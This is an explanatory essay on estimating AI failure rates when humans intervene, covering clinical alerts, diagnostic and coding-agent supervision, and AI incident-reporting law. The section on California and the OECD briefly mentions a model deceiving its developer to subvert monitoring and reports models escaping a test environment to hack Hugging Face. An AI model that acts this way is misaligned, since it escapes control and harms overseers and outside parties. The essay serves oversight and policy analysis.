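The bias can also run against the AI. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate without extra treatment. An AI system flags 100 patients, including 60 of those who will deteriorate. Nurses treat everyone it flags and prevent 45 of the 60 cases:

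| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Nurses treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Precision of the warnings | 60% | 15% |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the AI flagged | 60% | 27% |

The warnings are equally good in both columns. If the treatment were perfect, no flagged patient would deteriorate, so every warning would look like a false alarm even though the system had helped 60 people.

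*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) calls such treatments confounding medical interventions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes them from selective labels. The hospital knows what happened to every treated patient, but not what would have happened without treatment. Under selective labels, it has no outcome at all for some patients, such as a woman who never had a biopsy.

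A rescue on the road hides the software's failure, whereas a successful treatment hides the evidence that the warning was right.

Leaving out treated patients does not solve the problem, because those who remain are mostly patients the AI rated low-risk. If nurses come to trust the warnings over time and treat more of the flagged patients, measured precision also falls even though the model has not changed, and a hospital could wrongly conclude that the model is getting worse. The 2022 paper shows that valid monitoring is still possible if the hospital compares patients with similar characteristics over time. This works only if treatment is unrelated to any remaining differences in risk, or if the bias from choosing whom to treat stays constant.

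A hospital could instead run the model without showing anyone its warnings. That would reveal the 60% precision in the example, but not how much the warnings help. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that, for an alert at one fixed time, the number of flagged patients who deteriorate is the most cases the alert could prevent. In the example, that maximum is 60, and the nurses prevented 45.

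Prevented cases do not explain every low precision. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported a precision of 14.5% for a widely used model when it counted each hospital stay once. When it counted every prediction separately, precision was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Early treatment may have prevented sepsis in some of the flagged patients. But for the true precision per stay to be 50%, treatment would have had to prevent about 70% of the cases among them, which seems unlikely. Sepsis is rare among hospital patients, so even a good model will give many false alarms.

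### When clinicians overrule the AI

AI errors are easier to count in diagnosis than in driving because the AI's suggestion stays on file after a doctor rejects it. Researchers who know the right answer can still score it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation that counted the AI's errors whether or not the physician followed them. Physicians saw the AI's suggestions during 140 consultations, and the suggested diagnosis was wrong in 51 (36%). In 29 of the 51, the physician's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. In the other 22, the physician did not follow the AI. A clinic that recorded only the errors its doctors adopted would have found 29 in 140, or 21%.

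The study also gives a reason not to attribute all 29 to the AI. In another 120 consultations, the AI ran in the background, hidden from the physicians. It was wrong in 47, and the physicians made the same mistake on their own in 19 of those (40%). The share was higher when they could see the AI's suggestion (57%), but the difference could be due to chance.

Overrides are no more reliable than disengagements as a count of AI errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. In the remaining 71, the clinician was wrong, and the AI was either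 right or gave a different wrong diagnosis. Counting every rejection as an AI error would give 104 errors, although only 33 of the rejections clearly corrected one.

Mistaken overrides were also common in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of roughly 1,030 decisions. They got it right despite an incorrect suggestion in only 55 decisions (5%). Overruling a correct diagnosis is an error, whereas an unnecessary takeover on the road is usually harmless.

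These figures come from simulations and stored images, where no patient's care was at stake. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE system on 100 real patients before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it for reasons such as potential clinical harm or serious distress. None of the physicians stopped a chat.

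The supervisors could correct the AI without stopping a chat, since they were instructed to go over any errors or hallucinations with the patient immediately afterward. The AI may therefore have made errors even though no chat was stopped. Zero stops in 100 chats is also compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to a review of patients' charts eight weeks after the appointment. But the clinic had sent the treating clinician the chat transcript, including AMIE's list, before the appointment. If the list influenced the clinician's diagnosis, the 90% partly reflects agreement that AMIE caused.

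Many corrections also vary in degree. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. The vendor supplied this measure for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the measure depends heavily on who is editing. Physicians may also leave a note untouched either because it is accurate or because they haven't read it.

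The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance, because correcting a dangerous dose may change one word while harmless reformatting may affect half the note. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians correct names and drug doses but also turn long paragraphs into bullet lists.

### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands for a programmer. The programmer can refuse a command, interrupt the agent while it works, or let it finish and ask for changes. Of these, only interrupting the agent closely resembles a driver taking over from a self-driving car.

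Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how these habits change with experience of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

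Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the same agent would look less reliable by its interruption rate when experienced users run it, because refusing a command beforehand does not count as an interruption. Some of the difference may also arise because people who dislike the product are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

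Interruptions, like takeovers, have many causes. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Even the first group includes cases in which the user had forgotten to mention something.

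Approvals are weak evidence that a person judged a command safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Most commands are probably harmless, but the company suspects that many people approve them without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

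On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check blocks risky commands and lets the others through. When it blocks a command that a person would have refused, no human takeover occurs, so human refusals could fall sharply even if the agent doesn't improve. A comparison of intervention rates before and after that date would need to include the automated blocks.

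Most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the result of another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that it had failed. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these interventions. The volunteers were early adopters and may be more demanding than most users.

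### Success rates for rescued tasks

An AI judge gave 87.5% of the SWE-chat sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. The judge read the whole conversation, so a session could score well because the user had spotted the agent's mistakes and explained how to fix them. Only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the developers' saved work, and the developers discarded about 30%.

Suppose an agent finishes 55 of 100 tasks alone, finishes another 30 after a person corrects it, and fails the other 15. The agent's developer can truthfully advertise a success rate of 85%. Counting the corrected tasks as failures lowers the rate to 55%. The rate without help lies between the two, because the agent might have caught some of its mistakes itself. As with the estimand strategies for driving, the right figure depends on the decision. A programmer who will supervise the agent needs the 85%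 figure, while a company planning to leave it unattended overnight needs the rate without help.

Product figures usually measure the person and the agent together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions. It counted a session as a verified success if an AI classifier judged that the person had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. A task could therefore count as a success even if the person had to rescue it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those led by novices ended in verified success, compared with 15% of those led by experts, after adjustment for the type and value of the work.

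The gap suggests that a good supervisor can greatly improve the agent's apparent performance. But the two measures are not independent, because the classifier rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. User complaints also counted as evidence of trouble, so a session in which the user missed a bug would show fewer signs of trouble than one in which the user caught it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether people later used the code or threw it away.

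Unlogged failures can inflate the figures further. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 10% of all sessions and were scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by excluding human help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task would take a human and whether a model can complete it with no human interaction, so a task finished with a person's help cannot count as a success. This comes closer to measuring unsupervised performance, but the tasks may be tidier than real work. A product's success rate can therefore exceed the same agent's benchmark score just because users are helping it.

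Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is better evidence of progress than Tesla's falling crash and disengagement rates, because if users had merely stopped correcting the agent, it should have failed more of the hard tasks. Some of the improvement may still have come from staff learning to give clearer instructions.

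### A payment error after 20 days

The 30-second window that NHTSA uses for crashes would be almost useless for code. A longer window would only partly solve the problem, as the example of a hypothetical online shop shows.

An agent writes a function that sends card payments to a bank. If the bank has not replied after 60 seconds, the function sends the payment again without checking whether the first attempt went through. A reviewer thinks a minute is too long to keep customers waiting and rewrites the timing code to retry after five seconds. She doesn't notice the missing check, and the shop starts using the code that afternoon. Twenty days later, on a busy morning, the bank takes 20 seconds to reply, and the shop charges 300 customers twice.

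| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Blame the last editor | The failure counts against the reviewer |
| Blame the origin of the fault | The failure counts against the agent |
| Count failures within 14 days of release | The failure does not count |
| Count failures within 30 days of release | The failure counts against the agent's change |

Blaming the last editor is the least useful rule because it would attribute nearly every fault that survives a partial rewrite to the human. Blaming the fault's origin correctly identifies the missing check but leaves out the reviewer's part in the failure, since nobody would have been charged twice that morning with the agent's original 60-second wait. Counting failures within a fixed period treats the agent and the reviewer as a team, which is fair to both, but the result depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

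The shop can test these explanations by running three versions of the code with the bank's reply delayed by 20 seconds. The agent's original version works, the reviewer's version charges customers twice, and the reviewer's version with the missing check added works. The failure therefore required both the agent's omission and the reviewer's edit. The original version would also have failed, but only if the bank took more than a minute to reply.

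Software records can also misidentify the origin of a fault. Programmers often trace faults with git blame, which shows who last changed each line. If the repair alters a line that a reviewer had rewritten, git blame will name her, even though the agent caused the fault by leaving out a check.

### Three rules, three verdicts on agent code

Researchers have used versions of all three rules on real projects, with different results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced fixed bugs back to the changes that seemed to have caused them. Agents' contributions were slightly less likely than humans' to contain such a change.

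*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined the last change to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change 0.33 times as often as its share of all changes would predict. The paper presents this as evidence against the idea that AI systematically introduces more defects, but notes that being the last change before a fix does not prove that the change caused the bug.

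Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found the opposite when they looked for later fixes to merged pull requests (sets of changes that a project has accepted) over a fixed period of 30 days. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' contributions as for humans' in the same projects (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The studies covered different projects and periods, so the rules may not explain the whole disagreement. But the last-editor rule probably favours agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that humans made 87.7% of the later modifications to agents' code, so a human will often be the last editor before a fix, even if the agent introduced the bug.

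It can also be difficult to tell who wrote the code. The researchers audited 325 merged contributions attributed to agents and classed 21.8% as mixed work and 6.2% as human work. Tracing adds more errors. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which line-by-line methods identified the right change only 75% to 91% of the time.

The 30-day rule does not require anyone to identify the author of each line, but it misses late failures. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified fix within 30 days for 4.5% of agents' contributions, and half of those fixes came in the first week. They describe their rates as minimums, partly because they did not look for later fixes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows each change for 90 days, which should catch more of the late failures.

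Coincidence is a much bigger problem in software than on the road, because programmers often return to the same files. In 22.9% of cases, a later fix touched the same file as the agent's contribution within 30 days, but closer examination confirmed a link between the two in only about a fifth of these. A long window is therefore useful only if somebody checks each case.

Requiring a longer follow-up can also change which code researchers study, because it excludes recent code. Rahman and colleagues compared how soon people modified code written by Devin, a highly autonomous agent, and code written by humans. With at least five months of follow-up, Devin's lines were modified at 0.90 times the human rate. When the researchers required eight months, the ratio rose to 1.70. The longer requirement excluded 62% of Devin's lines, including one very large contribution that people had hardly modified.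 When the researchers excluded the same code but followed the rest for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72, so the increase came from excluding that code rather than from the extra months of observation.

### What carries over from driving

The formula for supervised cars, in which the observed failure rate is u × (1 − q), also works for a programmer who approves or refuses whole commands. If the agent proposes 10 destructive commands in every 1,000 (u = 1%) and the programmer refuses nine of them (q = 90%), one gets through. The formula does not work when people edit the agent's output, because an edit can remove one fault, leave another and add a third.

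The warning about falling intervention rates also applies to how often people edit AI-written medical notes or refuse an agent's commands. Good supervision makes an AI that writes code or proposes diagnoses look better than it is, as it does with driving software, but it can make a system that issues warnings look worse.

Software also offers a better way to find out what an intervention prevented. A company can restore a project to just before a person interrupted and let the agent continue in an isolated copy. By doing this 100 times, it can estimate the probability of failure, whereas Waymo's simulations gave a single result for each takeover. Baumann and colleagues report that other researchers have already turned SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with simulated users.

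Such replays are less reliable when the agent's actions affect people or systems outside the copy. If the agent emails a customer, for example, a replay cannot show for certain how the customer would have responded. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but these may include some of the most harmful failures.

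## Designing incident reports that keep the evidence

Simulations, expert reviews and replays all need a recording of the moment a person stepped in. Reporting rules influence which recordings companies keep and share, and most of those for AI apply only after serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries and lists seven features that distinguish reporting schemes, including the degree to which a risk has turned into harm.

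In a hypothetical case, an AI system ranks emergency calls by urgency and puts a man with a heart attack last. A dispatcher reads the notes, overrules the ranking and sends an ambulance at once, and the man recovers. The dispatcher's correction is the only evidence of a mistake that could easily have killed him.

### Existing law: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes the ranking of emergency calls as high-risk, and Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the legal definition of a serious incident: "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

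- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
- "serious harm to property or the environment"
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"

The provider does not have to report the heart attack call. The draft gives misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction, but this misclassification led to no harm, and the Commission notes that the Act contains no duty to report mere incidents. The dispatch centre doesn't have to tell the provider about the mistake either, so the provider may never learn of it.

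If the dispatcher had noticed half an hour later and the man had died, Article 73 of the EU AI Act would have required the provider to report the death within 10 days of learning of it. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. If the man had survived only because surgeons operated, that would probably count too, because the draft treats medical intervention to prevent a life-threatening illness or lasting impairment as serious harm. So a report can be required when doctors intervene to treat the patient, but not when someone corrects the AI's output.

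The Act handles failed takeovers better because it has no attribution window. Instead, the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction, so a provider cannot avoid reporting an incident just because a human had control for the last 31 seconds. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a provider could argue that a clumsy takeover was such an error.

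A serious incident also triggers a duty to preserve evidence. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft mentions changes to log files and sensor data. If somebody catches a failure in time, Article 73 does not stop the provider from retraining the system and overwriting the logs.

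Some of the best-documented kinds of takeover fall outside Article 73. Motor vehicles have their own EU legislation, so the Article does not cover a self-driving car. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other harm to EU device law, which also covers incidents that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. An EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption to essential services. EU lawmakers have therefore written reporting duties for averted harm before, but did not put one in Article 73.

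Article 73 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists it as in force. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls this delay the amendment's most significant change. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as emergency calls, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until those rules apply, it is doubtful whether any provider has to report under Article 73.

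Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting template for these models covers related patterns, including data on near misses. But providers fill it in only after a serious incident, so near misses that never lead to one can go unreported.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a similar gap in the code of practice OpenAI has signed. The code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for unintended model behavior that does no measurable harm.

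### Existing law and guidance: California and the OECD

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds. Three require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, results in death or bodily injury.
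- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

The fourth kind, which does not require harm, occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring." This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Catching a model disabling its own monitoring might therefore count as a reportable incident, but stopping a model from deleting a customer's database does not, unless the model also used deception of this dangerous kind.

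In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena conclude that SB 53 arguably did not require a report of the break-in, and neither did the laws of New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the break-in reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be. If a successful attack on an outside company is a borderline case, an attack that somebody blocked is even less likely to require a report.

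The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a common reporting framework in 2025 that governments can adopt voluntarily. It separates incidents from hazards. In an AI incident, somebody's development or use of an AI system, or a malfunction in one, causes actual harm, whether directly or not. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. (This is a different idea from the hazard in survival analysis, which is a rate.)

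The framework would cover the heart attack call as an AI hazard, but the same category includes a dangerous flaw that a tester finds before anyone uses the system. An analyst estimating an unsupervised failure rate needs to separate the two, because only the call is a failure that happened in use. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission said it wants its rules to align with the OECD's work, but Article 73 covers only incidents.

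### Older rules that count averted harm

US device law has required reports of some harmless malfunctions for decades. Under Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if information reasonably suggests either of the following:

- One of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.
- One of its devices has malfunctioned, and that device or a similar one would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if the malfunction recurred.

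A malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the call-ranking software were a medical device sold in the US, its manufacturer would probably have to report the heart attack call, normally within 30 days.

The recurrence test requires judging only what the same mistake would be likely to do if it happened again, which avoids the difficult question of what would have happened to this patient without the dispatcher. But a manufacturer could argue that another dispatcher would catch the mistake next time. A rule for supervised AI should therefore require the assumption that nobody would be there to correct it.

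The rule has two other weaknesses when a human supervises the device. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, so the manufacturer may not hear of a mistake that a nurse corrected. And a manufacturer could say that an AI system advertised as 95% accurate is performing to specification when it gets the other 5% of decisions wrong. California's new vehicle rules have a similar problem when software works as designed but cannot handle the situation.

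Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international treaty on civil aviation, defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. The definition does not require a malfunction, and its examples include near collisions that required an avoidance manoeuvre. A near collision therefore still counts as a serious incident when the pilot swerves in time, but if a supervisor brakes in time, there is usually no record outside the company.

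The United States also has a confidential channel for less serious events. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA removes details that identify the reporter. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The reports help show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to send them.

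| Scheme | Status | Does the heart attack call count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law, with the high-risk rules postponed | No |
| California SB 53 | Law | No |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | Yes, as a hazard |
| US device rules | Law for medical devices | Probably, if the software were a device |
| Annex 13 | International standard for aircraft | The aviation equivalent would be a serious incident |

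### Proposal: a minimum record

Operators would fill in the record proposed here for every failure and for a selection of takeovers, and add monthly totals for the whole fleet. No existing law requires such a record. Most of the fields hold facts that a machine can log, which keeps them separate from later judgements about blame.

| Field | Bias that it helps to detect or correct |
|---|---|
| Times of the first human input, the handover and the first harm | Results that depend on the attribution window or on how quickly the controls disengage |
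| Who or what started the takeover | Human mistakes blamed on the AI, and AI mistakes blamed on the human |
| Reason for the takeover, in the overseer's words | Planned takeovers mistaken for rescues, or the reverse |
| Conditions up to the takeover | Informative censoring, as far as weighting can correct it |
| The system's state and planned action | Averted failures missing from the failure count |
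| Outcomes at several windows | Late harm that a short window leaves out or moves to the manual group |
| Follow-up after the handover, including who was in control and when observation ended | Lost cases mistaken for safe ones, and exposure missing from the denominator |
| Exposure for the whole fleet, by software version and type of work | Raw counts mistaken for rates, and easy work mistaken for good software |
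| Takeovers for the whole fleet, by reason | A fall in failures that comes from more rescues |

The overseer should give the reason for taking over before anyone reviews the event, because people who know how an event ended may remember it differently. A few spoken words, recorded automatically, would be enough. "Someone was crossing" is more useful than a choice between "safety" and "other", and a reviewer can assign the category later.

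The system's planned action is the easiest field to lose. Once the human takes over, the software replans based on what the human does, and the plan it had just before the takeover may be gone within seconds. Similarly, a coding tool should save the command that the programmer refused, and a hospital should save the AI's diagnosis before a doctor edits it. The hospital should also record whether anyone tested or treated the patient afterwards, because otherwise a correct warning that was dismissed will look the same as a false one.

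The windows should suit the work. They could be five seconds, 30 seconds and a day for a car, while 30 and 90 days would make more sense for code. If the record also gives the exact time of any harm, an analyst can apply whatever window a regulator later prefers without asking the company for new data.

The analyst also needs data on uneventful drives to correct for informative censoring by weighting. The operator could save the conditions at random moments, for example once per 1,000 engaged miles. The hypothetical fleet's 10 million miles would yield 10,000 short extracts, which would take far less storage than saving everything.

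### Proposal: a sample record

In this invented event, a test driver supervises a robotaxi on a wet evening. The car prepares to turn right across the path of a cyclist. The driver brakes, the cyclist passes unharmed, and a van then hits the stopped robotaxi from behind.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First human input | Brake pedal, 0.2 seconds before the handover |
| Handover | 5:42:07 pm |
| First harm | Van hits the car 8.4 seconds after the handover; $600 damage, nobody hurt |
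| Who started the takeover | Test driver; the system had given no warning |
| Reason | "It was going to cut off the bike" |
| Conditions | Rain, dusk, 25 mph limit, cyclist approaching on the right |
| System's state | Had detected the cyclist but lost track of them 1.1 seconds before the handover |
| Planned action | Turn right at 12 mph without giving way |
| Outcomes | None within 5 seconds; one collision within 30 seconds; nothing further within a day |
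| Follow-up | Driver kept manual control for 2.1 miles, back to the depot; observation complete |
| Fleet totals for the month | 412,000 engaged miles; 1,960 takeovers, of which drivers described 1,410 as planned |
| Later review | Car hits the cyclist in 83 of 100 simulations; the takeover probably contributed to the van's collision |

An ordinary crash record would show that a van hit a stationary car that was under human control, and would omit the cyclist. The event would count against the system as one minor collision with a 30-second window, but would not count with a five-second window. Current federal rules would not require the company to report it, because the damage was below $1,000 and the other vehicle hit the company's car.

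The fuller record shows that the takeover prevented an expected 0.83 collisions with a cyclist and probably helped to cause a minor collision with a van. The takeover was clearly a good idea, but an analyst can count both effects without having to decide that.

The later review belongs in its own row because its result may change. If a better simulator finds contact in only 40 of 100 runs, the company should add the new result and keep the old one. The times and the planned action would stay the same.

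### Proposal: what to publish

Companies should publish the components of the failure rate separately, so that readers can choose the ones that fit their question. For the hypothetical fleet, the results would look like this:

| Published figure | Number | Per million engaged miles |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged failures | 10 | 1 |
| Failures within 5 seconds of a takeover | 6 | 0.6 |
| Failures 5 to 30 seconds after a takeover | 3 | 0.3 |
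| Later failures traced to the situation before the takeover | 1 | 0.1 |
| **All failures that happened** | **20** | **2** |
| Averted failures, according to reviewers | 80 (77 to 95) | 8 (7.7 to 9.5) |
| Unsupervised failures, using the reviews | 100 (97 to 115) | 10 (9.7 to 11.5) |
| Unsupervised failures, from counts alone | 10 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 |

The gap between the last two rows shows how much the estimate for the software alone depends on the reviewers' judgement.

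The company can estimate the 80 averted failures without reviewing every takeover. Of the fleet's 990 takeovers, 980 ended without a crash. Suppose 300 of these involved hard braking or a sharp swerve. The company reviews all 300 and a random quarter of the other 680. Reviewers find 76 averted crashes in the first group and one in the second. Because they reviewed only a quarter of the second group, that one counts as four, and the estimate is 76 + 4 = 80. Sampling error gives a 95% range of about 77 to 95, and the company reviews 470 recordings instead of 980.

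A real report would have to widen that range to allow for the reviewers' own error rates.

### Cost, confidentiality and over-reporting

Reviewing takeovers could take a lot of staff time. Waymo's Phoenix cars had more than 29,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. If Tesla's customers took over once every 10 miles, there would be about 190 million takeovers a year, too many for any company to review by hand.

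Sampling solves most of this problem, but a purely random sample would be wasteful. If one takeover in 1,000 prevents a crash, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 such cases, and that number could easily be 4 or 17 by chance. Companies should therefore review a larger share of the takeovers that look dangerous, as in the fleet example, but still review some of the rest, because a gentle touch of the brake can also prevent a crash.

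Reporting can also burden regulators. The Commission argues in its draft that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities could receive a flow of reports that require no action. This is a good objection to a separate report on every takeover, since most takeovers are harmless, but a weaker one to a monthly table of totals. The FDA already lets manufacturers of many devices combine malfunction reports into quarterly summaries, and Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for AI events that do not need an urgent response.

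A good compromise would require a prompt individual report only when serious harm would probably have followed if nobody had stepped in, whether or not anything malfunctioned. The company will not always know at first whether an incident meets that test. Arnold and Llerena criticise laws that require companies to establish complicated facts before they report, since the report is meant to establish those facts. A scheme could avoid this problem by accepting a preliminary report based on reasonable suspicion. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report for serious incidents.

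Confidentiality is a reasonable concern for some report fields but not others. The system's planned action may reveal how the software works, and video from a car may show a child on the way to school. Neither needs to be public. The regulator could receive the written record while the company keeps the raw recordings for a fixed period and hands them over on request. The AI Act already requires authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only data they strictly need.

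Keeping the totals secret is much harder to justify. A competitor would learn little about Tesla's software from the number of crashes between five and 30 seconds after a takeover, but publishing that number would settle much of the argument about the company's attribution window. For a small operator with few events, a regulator could combine several months of data before publishing.

### Discouraging takeovers

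If every takeover counts against an operator, the easiest way to improve its record is to tell supervisors to wait longer before taking over. This is the most serious objection, because a badly designed reporting scheme could cause crashes.

Even the published bounds could create this incentive. Suppose the fleet's supervisors become reluctant to intervene. They take over in 60 of the 100 dangerous situations instead of 90, and on 300 harmless occasions instead of 900. The upper bound for the unsupervised failure rate falls from 100 to 40 per million miles, which makes the system look safer. But engaged crashes rise from 10 to 40, and if one in nine rescues still fails, total crashes rise from 20 to about 47.

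A regulator should therefore judge a supervised service mainly by its total failures, which would have more than doubled in this example. It should never rank companies by their number of takeovers or set a target for reducing takeovers. Operators should follow the same rule with their own staff, because a driver who loses a bonus for braking too often will brake less.

If companies publish averted failures, one that honestly reviews its takeovers and finds 80 averted crashes may look worse than a competitor that reviews none. Reports can correct for this by treating every takeover that a company has not reviewed, directly or through a random sample, as a possible failure. The competitor would then have to publish a range of 1 to 100 failures per million miles, while the honest company could publish 9.7 to 11.5. Anyone deciding whether to allow driverless operation could reasonably plan for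 the top of each company's range.

Companies might also describe rescues as planned takeovers, but random audits would make this risky. If a company mislabelled 30 rescues and the regulator checked a random tenth of all its supposedly planned takeovers, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30. The auditors would still have to recognise it as a rescue, which is another reason to preserve the action the system had planned.

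The people who take over also need protection. A test driver may fear that reporting a bad software decision will annoy their employer, and a nurse may fear blame for nearly following the AI's advice. EU whistleblower law protects people who report infringements of the AI Act, but a failure that somebody caught may not be an infringement. The Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

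Aviation offers a better model. A body with no power to punish could receive confidential reports directly from drivers, clinicians and programmers. Honestly reporting an unintentional mistake would protect the reporter from penalties, but would not excuse recklessness or prevent an injured person from suing. The reports would be voluntary, so nobody should calculate a failure rate from them, but they could expose gaps in a company's figures. If test drivers described 12 rescues in a month when their employer reported three, the regulator would know which recordings to request.
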